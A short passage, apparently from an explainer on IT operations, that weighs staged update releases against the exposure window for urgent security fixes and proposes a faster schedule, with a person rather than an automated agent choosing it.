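With the staged release described earlier, an update that ruined every laptop it reached would cost $10,000 instead of $5,000,000 if the release stopped at the first group of 20. But delaying a security fix, unlike delaying a printer driver, leaves laptops open to attack. Mondaq quotes Microsoft's finding that the median time from the discovery of a flaw to a working attack has fallen well below 24 hours. The release schedule in the CrowdStrike example takes at least 32 hours to reach the last group, so most of the company's laptops could still be exposed when the attacks began.

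For an urgent flaw, the company could cut the third group's wait from 24 hours to six, so the last group would start after 14 hours instead of 32. It could also put the computers that attackers can reach from the internet into an earlier group. The first 20 laptops should still have their full two hours. A person, not the agent, should choose the faster schedule.
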